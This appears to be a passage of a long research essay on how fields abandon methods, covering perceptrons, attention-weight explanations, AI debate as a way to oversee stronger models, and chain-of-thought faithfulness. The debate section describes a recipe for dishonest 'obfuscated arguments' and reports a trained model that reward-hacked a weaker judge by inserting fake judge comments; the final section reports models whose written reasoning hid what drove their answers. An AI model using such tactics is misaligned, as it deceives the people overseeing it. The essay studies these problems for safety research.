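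Retractions give a rough upper limit on what a label on a paper could achieve. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical papers in which retraction cut yearly citations by 65% and 69%, compared with similar papers. A link should have a much smaller effect on citations, because it shows only that somebody disagrees with the paper, not that the journal no longer stands behind it. For M, a link would only need to stop readers from treating the result as final. It wouldn't need to reduce citations, because the original experiment may be sound.

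Even official warnings can come too late. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and put other notices on 79, on average five years after publication. Citations peaked after about four to five years whether or not a paper had a notice, and the notices made little difference. Other cases may differ, since these papers share an author, but a warning can't do much for people who have already read the paper and don't return to it.

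A forum can add a link to a rebuttal within hours, but many people would still miss it. Suppose 50 researchers could be using M. 20 read the negative post in its first week, 10 read it later, and 20 only hear about it from colleagues. If the post's author adds the link in the second week, it can reach only the 10 later readers, unless the others come back. If half of the 10 follow it, five more people will read the rebuttal. The forum could reach some of the first-week readers by notifying them, but the 20 who never opened the post would depend on their colleagues to pass the news on.

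In the cascade model, five readers might be enough to start a change if the rebuttal made them rely on their own tests again. But the economists who didn't mention comments on their own papers had almost certainly read those comments, so a link to a rebuttal can't make people accept it or mention it to anyone else.

Links would also give bad rebuttals a larger audience. The original authors may have a good answer (37 of the 56 economics comments drew a published reply), and critics sometimes revise their own claims. A link to the whole exchange would be safer than a link to the rebuttal alone. It would work best beside a sentence stating the conditions under which M failed and those under which it succeeded, since many readers will read only that sentence.

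## Case histories with long records: perceptrons and attention weights

Citation records miss people who drop a method without writing about it. A historian can find some of them by interviewing researchers about why they left and reading funders' decisions. These sources can show who knew what, and when, but they can't show how often negative verdicts are wrong, because people mostly remember the cases in which a rejected method came back.

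Potts reassures interpretability researchers by listing fields that people once considered irrelevant: theoretical physics, number theory, information theory and neural networks. All four later succeeded, but a list of such successes can't include a field that people were right to dismiss. Suppose researchers reject 100 methods, 10 of them wrongly, and later revive 3 of those 10. Someone who looks only at the revivals will see three wrong verdicts out of three, even though 90 of the 100 were right.

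A hostile critic or a sudden loss of interest is poor evidence that a negative verdict was wrong, because both also occur with verdicts that stand. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large metal bars, but other groups could not find the signals. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute and concluded that one critic had set out to "kill" Weber's findings as fast as possible. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, compares this critic to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two AI researchers who wanted to do the same to an early neural network called the perceptron. Neural networks later regained support, but physicists still reject Weber's detections, and the waves that other instruments detected in 2015 were far too weak for his bars to pick up. Analog computers lost most of their customers in the mid-1960s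 and never regained them.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. It has a grid of inputs, called the "retina", with fixed connections to a set of association units. Each association unit responds to its own part of the retina. An output unit multiplies each association unit's signal by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights after each mistake. If some setting of the weights solves the task, training finds one in a finite number of steps.

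For some tasks no such setting exists. The usual example is exclusive-or, in which a unit should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. With weights a and b and threshold t, the total is 0 when both inputs are off. The unit must not fire then, so t can't be negative. Each input alone must make the unit fire, so a and b are both greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

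In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons whose association units each see only a small part of the retina. One concerned connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Some long figures are in two pieces that can be joined by a change at either the left end or the right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. If the ends are too far apart for any unit to see both, each change adds its own fixed amount to the perceptron's total, just as each input does in exclusive-or. If either change alone takes the total over the threshold, both together must do so too, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

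They also showed that to tell whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, at least one association unit must be connected to the entire retina. Popular accounts often reduce this result to the two-input case, exclusive-or. *The Perceptron* (2026), an article from the Indian Institute of Science, says that Rosenblatt's first machine could never solve exclusive-or. In principle, though, it could do so with an association unit connected to both inputs. The need for units with more and more connections as the retina grew was a more serious difficulty, because it meant that success with small pictures gave little reason to expect success with large ones.

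These proofs cover networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Adding one unit between the inputs and the output is enough for exclusive-or. The extra unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. If both input weights are 1 and the output unit's threshold is 0.5, either input alone gives a total of 1, and both together give 0. Researchers knew about this remedy by 1961, but they lacked a way to train networks with several layers, because nobody had a reliable rule for deciding which of the earlier weights to change after a mistake.

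Minsky and Papert offered a guess about whether deeper networks could learn. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and acknowledged that somebody might still discover a powerful learning theorem.

The book nevertheless came to stand for the failure of neural networks in general. IISc credits it with triggering the first "AI winter", a long slump in the field, and according to an Open University course page, it is often credited with ending the perceptron's generous funding. A 1988 study sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, similarly linked the agency's own retreat from neural networks to the exclusive-or problem.

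Minsky and Papert's accounts of their book's influence changed as neural networks went in and out of fashion. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". By 1988 neural networks were fashionable again, and Papert complained that AI researchers had treated the book as proof that such networks were universally bad. In his essay *One AI or Many?*, available from Daily Papert, he compared the standard history to a fairy tale in which he had a part.

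### What had already happened by 1969

In 1989 Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. By their accounts, two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks before the book came out.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford spent years on networks with several adjustable layers. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 the group moved to antennas and signal filters, where its rule for training a single layer worked very well. Other engineers later used the rule in telephone modems.

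The second group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), got stuck on the same training problem while its money ran out. By 1966 it had hired one of Minsky's former students and begun work on a robot using symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

Rosenblatt, who led the third group, also acknowledged the difficulties. In 1962 he published a list of fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layers efficiently and how to separate a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness. Specialists therefore had good reason to worry about perceptrons seven years before the book.

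Minsky may still have influenced them. He had argued against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s, published some of his objections in 1961 and occasionally advised SRI. Olazaran thinks these arguments contributed to the decline. Looking back, Widrow instead blamed his group's failure to train deeper networks. He considered the book's theorems irrelevant because his group was already studying more complicated networks.

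Rosenblatt's funding problems also began before 1969. His main backer, the Office of Naval Research, could offer around $40,000 or $50,000 for a project, far less than his planned machines would have cost. ARPA (later DARPA) could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it preferred symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. American science funding had grown more slowly from about 1965, and a rule in the 1970 defence budget required military research to have a direct military use. A colleague blamed that rule for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants.

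Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind his research with Minsky and said they had wanted to stop money and effort from going into work they considered misleading, though the field was already short of both.

Most of this testimony was given more than twenty years after the events, by witnesses who had their own decisions to defend. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, also starts from a sociological theory in which evidence alone never ends a controversy, and therefore looks for the explanation in alliances and rhetoric. Olazaran attributes the popular story to symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy. That may well explain why people kept telling the story, but it explains less about why Widrow left, since his group had the simpler reason that it couldn't train its deeper networks.

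### Who carried on, and what changed

Rosenblatt continued to build perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971. His last project, Tobermory, was a machine meant to see, hear and speak. His colleague David Block answered Minsky and Papert's book in a 1970 review, arguing that they had mistaken a first step for the finished design. He added that people can't tell at a glance whether a tangled figure is connected, or whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception doesn't need to either. These were fair points, but Block had no way to train deeper networks and could only say that they looked promising.

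Others, including Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, worked on neural networks through the 1970s, away from the centres of AI research. Paul Werbos developed a training method similar to the one that later succeeded, but met considerable resistance to applying it to neural networks. His experience is better evidence that the verdict did harm than anything that happened to Widrow or SRI, because by then he had a solution to offer.

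In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version, called backpropagation. It starts from the error at the output, works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed, and adjusts all the weights a little. The calculation needs units whose output changes smoothly. Groups in the 1960s had mostly used units that were either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually had no visible effect and didn't show whether to raise or lower the weight.

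Backpropagation was not guaranteed to find a solution, but it worked well in its inventors' tests. Researchers returned to neural networks in large numbers without the learning theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for. About 1,500 people attended a neural network conference in San Diego in 1987, and 2,200 attended its successor a year later. DARPA approved $33 million for a 28-month programme. Minsky and Papert renewed their criticism in 1988, but this time few people accepted it.

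Computers had also improved. Duede and Evans note that limits on computing power, storage and data had made symbolic methods more attractive in the early decades. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the naval office, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. If he was right, most groups lost little by leaving when they did. The more damaging mistake would have been to treat the question as settled in the following years, when computers were getting faster and Werbos was looking for an audience. Nobody can say how long this delayed progress, because better hardware and a better training method arrived within the same two decades.

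### Whether attention weights explain anything

The perceptron story depends on old memories, but the more recent dispute over attention weights took place almost entirely in public. Many language systems of the 2010s were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each word. An attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network bases its answer on the weighted average of the hidden states. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reasons for the answer.

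In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice of treating attention weights as explanations. They reasoned that if attention weights explain an answer, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each word. For film reviews, the average agreement between the two rankings was about 0.37, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. Comparing the weights with the effect of removing each word in turn gave similar results.

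The permutation test shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and left the rest of the network unchanged. The prediction often barely changed. The adversarial test searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For one scathing film review, the network had originally put much of its attention on the word "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 1%.

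Different attention weights can produce nearly the same answer because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state. For example, if each word's state would by itself give a score between 2.0 and 2.2, any weighted average of those scores also lies between 2.0 and 2.2.

In some cases, such as when the network found signs of diabetes in hospital notes, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them did change the answer. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that they had tested only a few attention mechanisms, mostly in recurrent networks, and that a network might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights by itself. They left these limits out of the abstract, where they concluded that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations", and they left the word "standard" out of the title.

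### The reply and its own tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within months, first in a blog post and then in a paper, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the comparison with other importance measures convincing but objected to the rest. A network computes its attention weights with a component that is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and chosen new weights separately for each text. The average film review in the data had 179 words, so the search had 179 numbers to adjust and only one score to preserve. Finding alternative weights this way didn't show that any trained network would produce those weights, and a second explanation can exist without making the first one false.

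Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests. They first set all the attention weights to the same value, which lowered the score by less than 0.01 on two news-sorting tasks. Attention was contributing almost nothing to those tasks, so shuffling the weights could hardly have mattered, and they set the tasks aside. Next they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting points, to see how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive. They were fairly stable for single sentences from film reviews.

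The third test was a fairer version of the adversarial search. Instead of picking weights for one text at a time, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to minimise

(difference from the first network's predictions) − λ × (difference from its attention weights)

where λ sets how strongly training favours unusual attention. They found such networks for all four remaining tasks, with scores about as good as the originals. They conceded that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, although the earlier method had greatly exaggerated how easy.

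Finally, they gave the weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, the classifier should have performed equally well with the original and adversarial ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a system finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Task | Original network | Original network, equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, original network's weights | Simple classifier, adversarial weights |
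|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversarial weights did badly on three of the four tasks, so the original weights do pick out useful words. But a word can be useful to the simple classifier even if the original network didn't rely on it. Some of the gains are also tiny. On film review sentences, the simple classifier scored 0.817 when it learned its own weights and 0.824 with the original network's weights, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,725 test sentences.

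The two papers' findings conflict much less than their titles do, and much of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. Attention weights can still offer a plausible reason for a network's answer, of the sort a person might give afterwards. But both papers give reasons for caution to anyone who wants a faithful account of how the network reached that answer, because Wiegreffe and Pinter also warned against reading attention as the one true account.

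### How later papers tell it

Later papers differ in how carefully they describe the dispute. *Order in the Court* (2021) calls the original an "influential critique", cites the objections and lists several techniques the critique inspired for making attention a better explanation. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) says the claim "surprised the field", specifies that the experiments used a simple recurrent model and gives the reply.

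*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) also presents both sides and their limits. However, it treats a finding about transformers, the newer type of network behind today's language models, as contradicting Jain and Wallace, who had tested mainly recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace's abstract could lead readers to see such a contradiction.

The fourth paper, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), reverses Jain and Wallace's finding. It says they "proved" that one can easily find attention weights similar to the original ones that produce a different result, when they had found very different weights that produce the same result. Its discussion doesn't name Wiegreffe and Pinter, though it describes other work in favour of attention and warns that the evidence covers few kinds of network.

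Three of the four papers mention the reply, compared with about one in five references in the economics journals. Four papers are too few to establish a rate, and people who write about attention as an explanation are the most likely to know both sides. A fairer test would sample authors who mention the dispute only in passing. Still, this reply had unusual advantages. It came out in the same year as the original, and its title makes readers wonder what it answers. The two pairs of authors also helped each other. Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the online discussion, and the code they had released made the reply's experiments much quicker to run.

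A similar dispute concerns saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, still produced much the same maps, so those maps couldn't reveal much about what the network had learned. Plain gradients passed the test. In 2021 Yona and Greenfeld argued that some of the failures came from the choice of tasks. In 2023 Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can score well on such tests, and that randomising a network's upper layers preserves enough of its activity that even a good method's maps stay partly the same. As in the attention dispute, the critics mostly questioned what the test could prove. But *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* named the methods that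 failed and those that passed, which gave readers less excuse to reject all saliency maps.

### The four questions

The two cases differ first in who saw the evidence. The researchers who left neural networks in the mid-1960s had watched their own machines fail. Students who entered AI after 1969 could check the proofs about single-layer networks, but for deeper ones they had only Minsky and Papert's intuition and accounts of other people's failures. In the attention case, anyone could download the code and repeat the tests. Wiegreffe and Pinter reproduced the original scores before disputing what the scores meant.

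Three groups with different machines all failed to find a dependable way to train early neural networks with several layers, but all three had built their networks from on-off units, and that shared choice hid the solution. Their failures therefore didn't justify the general verdict that three independent failures ordinarily would. The attention result came from a single code base applied to about a dozen datasets. In a separate 2019 study, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith also found that attention weights were an unreliable guide to importance, so the case for caution had at least two sources.

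Work on neural networks shrank drastically in American AI but never stopped altogether. Minsky suggested that it shrank because he and Papert had spent an extra year proving all the easy theorems, leaving nothing for students to do. Work on attention weights as explanations also continued, and some of it tried to fix the faults that Jain and Wallace had reported.

Block disputed the verdict in 1970 but could not overturn it. Backpropagation later disproved the guess about deeper networks, though the theorems about single-layer perceptrons remain true. Wiegreffe and Pinter weakened the argument from the permutation and adversarial tests but accepted that attention weights agree only weakly with other measures of importance.

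Shared evidence is a better explanation than a cascade for why researchers first left neural networks. The long neglect that followed looks more like a cascade, since newcomers had little evidence of their own. But ARPA's preferences and the appeal of symbolic AI could also have produced it, and the surviving testimony isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The field may never have reached a negative verdict on attention weights. Researchers kept arguing about when the weights are informative, and the simple negative claim survived mainly in the title of "Attention is not Explanation".

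## Case history: AI debate after the obfuscated arguments post

The dispute over attention weights took place mostly in published papers. Research on AI debate is harder to follow, because much of it happened inside companies whose researchers seldom wrote about it publicly. In December 2020 a forum post described a serious weakness in the method. By 2023 at least one forum reader suspected that the post had discouraged people from working on debate, while researchers at the companies said the work was continuing.

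### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two copies of a system argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. Suppose one copy defends a bridge design that the judge can't evaluate. The other might argue that a single beam is too weak, which the judge can check without understanding the whole bridge.

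Developers train the system by rewarding the winner of each debate. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, training a system to win should also make it more honest. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that many safety researchers have heard of AI debate but don't realise it was proposed as a training method. Most experiments have left out the training and only measured whether a debate between existing models helps a judge, so a disappointing result from one of them is weaker evidence against the proposal than it looks.

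### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with human debaters and judges, using physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. The new rules would let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. That copy couldn't know which meaning would later be convenient.

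The team found no solution to what it called *obfuscated arguments*. In these, the dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with a long argument in which nearly every step is correct. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step.

Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for obfuscated arguments. A debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if their answer were wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports their answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that they can easily support a false conclusion.

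Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors nobody knew. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to reliably say which. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is hard. The physics arguments worried them more, because those arguments looked much like ones an honest debater might need.

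Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check 20. The judge will find the mistake 2% of the time. If the judge initially put the chance of a flaw at 50%, finding 20 correct steps lowers it only to 49.5%. But if a false conclusion needed 100 wrong steps, 20 checks would expose at least one of them about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that judges could still trust short arguments, and long ones that would be wrong only if they contained many mistakes.

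This was a real setback for the theory. The 2018 proposal included a proof that debate could settle questions whose full arguments were far too long for the judge to read, but the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, judges could trust little beyond what the debaters had enough computing power to verify.

The obfuscated arguments post said the problem "might be an important quantitative limitation" for debate and for a related method called iterated amplification, but it did not conclude that debate doesn't work. It credited Irving and others with raising the general difficulty years earlier. It added that people can often construct obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, which suggested that "there might be fairly general dishonest strategies that exploit this weakness". When a commenter asked whether other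 physics experts could find the flaws in these arguments, one of the post's two writers replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically and would be excited to see somebody do it.

Barnes and Christiano also mentioned that they had been thinking about a different approach that would help people trust what models learn from data without checking each answer in a debate. Readers might have paid more attention to this than to their careful wording, just as people in the cascade models learn from what others do.

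### Who lost interest?

The first reactions on the forum were not especially negative. One newsletter writer called the problem challenging, wasn't sure it would matter in practice, and wanted to see more work on it.

In July 2023, in a forum discussion of OpenAI's alignment plans, a reader wrote that interest in debate and iterated amplification seemed to have declined a lot outside OpenAI over the previous three years, judging from forum posts and researchers' public statements about their work. The reader asked whether the obfuscated arguments problem had made people less optimistic, but also suggested that they might simply have left debate to the big companies and moved on to topics that nobody was covering.

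A researcher involved in OpenAI's plans answered that the company would continue with this kind of work, and said they didn't understand why many people had changed their minds so much. In the researcher's view, there had never been good reason to think that debate would work for arbitrarily powerful systems, and the problem seemed unlikely to interfere for a while with some of the tasks that mattered most to OpenAI. The researcher added that many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic about versions of debate, but that most people who had worked on it recently didn't post much on the forums.

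One of the post's authors joined the discussion. The author still considered obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle to using debate with very powerful systems, but saw little sign yet of a practical problem with systems only modestly smarter than people. The author also doubted that the problem much affected what most researchers chose to work on, and said that methods of this general kind were central to alignment work at all the leading companies. In the author's view, researchers elsewhere had good reason to emphasize these methods less, because the work benefits a lot from large models and budgets.

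A forum can therefore give a misleading picture of a field. Suppose 40 people work on debate, but only the 10 outside the companies write forum posts. If 8 of those 10 move to other topics, posts about debate fall by about 80%, but the number of people working on it falls by only 20%. The 8 may have moved because they expect a company with more computing power to do the work better, not because they think debate is a bad idea.

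The two replies don't settle what happened. Both came from people who had invested in this kind of research, and they disagree about how much the problem affected the field. The OpenAI researcher accepted that it had made many people much more pessimistic, whereas the post's author doubted that it had changed many people's priorities. A yearly count of forum posts and published papers would be better evidence than anyone's impression, though it would miss unpublished work.

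### Were the models too weak?

The OpenAI researcher's best guess was that language models hadn't been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques, and that few people wanted to run more toy experiments or experiments with only human debaters. If so, researchers would have had little to report about debate even if nobody had heard of obfuscated arguments. The post's author also regretted working on such methods with GPT-3, because it had turned out to be too early to do so.

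*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* supports this explanation. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, the models had failed to engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds of argument. The new experiments, with versions of Claude 2, avoided these problems by having each debater write one opening argument without seeing the other's. The judge answered two-choice questions about a story that only the debaters could read. As the debaters and the judge trained together, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The update appeared on the forum several months after most of it was written, so even readers who followed the forum closely learned of this work late.

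A comparison between human and model debaters supports the same conclusion. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a researcher describes hiring half of New York University's debate team for a similar reading task. Judges did better after a debate than after *consultancy*, the usual baseline, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that has an even chance of being wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the same project found no such benefit when GPT-4 debated.

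But weak models can't explain every disappointing result. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran debates of one or two turns about reading passages, with people as both debaters and judges, and found that the debates did not make the judges significantly more accurate. This was a second negative result for debate, but it had nothing to do with obfuscated arguments, since such short debates leave hardly any room for them.

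### What later experiments found

By 2024, models were good enough for larger experiments. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which the 2018 proposal depends on. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the same pattern for a model trained to debate.

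Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind got more mixed results the same year on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the reading experiments may therefore have come from the debaters passing on useful quotations rather than from the judge getting better at spotting mistakes.

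In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge itself checked the critic's objections. This is a promising hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, so further rounds added little.

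People may benefit from debate more reliably than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The human experiments involved 507 people.

| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
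|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but most of the other tests with AI judges showed no gain comparable to the one with human judges. Human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 369 people and found that rhetorical tricks such as needless jargon moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right.

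All these experiments used debate to help a judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model through debate, as the original proposal intended. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model acted as the judge and decided the rewards. Without a critic, the model soon learned to win rewards by fooling the judge, for example by inserting comments that pretended to be from the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy steady matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

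The training worked only after the team limited the length of the critic's replies. In early runs without a limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing very long replies. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* also reports a problem with the critic. The solutions improved during training, but the critic learned to attack correct ones in such harsh language that the judge increasingly rejected them. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, another 2026 forum post, is less encouraging about training the critic. In its small experiments, adding a critic usually led to better solutions, but selecting the critic's most persuasive replies brought no measurable further gain.

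### What became of the original problem

These experiments used questions with known answers and mostly short exchanges, and none was designed to test whether a debater could win by hiding a flaw in a very long argument. Experimenters have mainly bypassed the problem, which is reasonable if debate is useful before anyone needs it for such arguments.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, in which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed new debate rules to address the obfuscated arguments problem. One debater, the *prover*, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true, without having to identify which is false. The prover then chooses a claim whose estimate it disputes, and the debate continues until it reaches a claim simple enough to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues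 proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

The most important condition is *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the overall answer much. An argument that needs 100 independent steps to be true fails this condition badly, because its conclusion is certain if every step is certain but only 37% likely if each step is 99% likely. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that the protocol gives no answer in such cases. Anthropic's 2023 plan similarly allowed a debate to end undecided if neither side made a complete case.

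Giving no answer is safer than giving a wrong one, but it doesn't help anyone who needs an answer. Barnes and Christiano had already made an exception for arguments that can survive a few errors, but they believed that such arguments can't justify many important decisions. The new protocol therefore narrows the problem but doesn't solve it. In a forum summary of the safety case, UK AISI still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of debate's needs, and announced that it aimed to "dramatically scale up" research on debate.

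*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports poor results from the first attempt to train models with the new rules, which used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's probabilities did not clearly improve, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol, and acknowledge that they used small models and shallow debates and didn't measure obfuscation. But they also call the failures structural and say that lack of scale doesn't fully explain them, which is hard to establish without testing larger models. A reader who remembers only the title could easily conclude from this single result that debate doesn't work.

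### Did the field reach a verdict?

Forum readers could read Barnes and Christiano's examples for themselves, but they couldn't tell from a few examples how often the dishonest strategy would succeed. Repeating the work was much harder, because it needed skilled debaters who knew physics. Most people who became pessimistic were probably trusting one team's experience, though the theoretical reason for concern was easier to check.

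Only that team had reported the problem in experiments with people. The problem was a limit on very long arguments, while Parrish and colleagues got null results with very short ones, and GPT-4 performed weakly because it wasn't capable enough. A newcomer who counted all three as evidence that "debate doesn't work" would have combined different kinds of failure. Better models could overcome GPT-4's weakness without solving the problem with very long arguments.

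Research on debate never stopped. Papers appeared in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and companies did further work that outsiders heard about late or not at all. By 2026, new teams were again posting debate experiments on the forum. No later study showed that Barnes and Christiano were wrong about obfuscated arguments. The 2025 protocol reduces the scope of the problem but does not eliminate it, and the training experiments suggest that debate can still be useful.

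"Field-wide cascade" is therefore a poor description of this case. Some forum readers may have given up on debate because others did, but there is too little testimony to distinguish this from a sensible decision to leave expensive research to the companies. A student choosing a topic in 2022 would have found it hard to tell the difference, because she could read the forum but not the companies' internal work.

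## Case history: reading a model's chain of thought

Few people outside the large companies could afford to test debate, but anyone with access to a suitable model can read its *chain of thought* (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. Reading this text is about the cheapest way for a researcher to investigate why a model gave a particular answer. After some well-known experiments in 2023 and 2025, many people decided that the text couldn't be trusted. Yet in July 2025, researchers from several leading companies jointly urged developers to invest in reading it.

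### Two meanings of "faithful"

A chain of thought is a *true account* if it describes how the model reached its answer. No experiment can fully check this, because nobody can yet describe everything that happens inside a large model. Researchers therefore often test for *dependence*, meaning that the answer follows from the written reasoning alone. If they change the reasoning and the answer stays the same, something other than the text must have produced the answer.

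Papers use "faithful" to mean both that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and that the reasoning is a true account of how the model reached the answer, though either can hold without the other. Suppose a model writes that Paris is in France and then answers that most Parisians speak French. It would have given the same answer without writing anything, so the answer doesn't depend on the text, but the explanation may still be true. An answer could also depend entirely on the text, but on something in the wording that human readers don't notice. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explained this difference in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post from autumn 2024. By then two much-cited studies had already used "faithful" in different ways.

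### The experiments of 2023

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions that biased them towards a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written reasoning justified those answers on other grounds and didn't mention the examples. The reasoning was therefore not a true account of how the models reached their answers, at least in a setting designed to mislead them.

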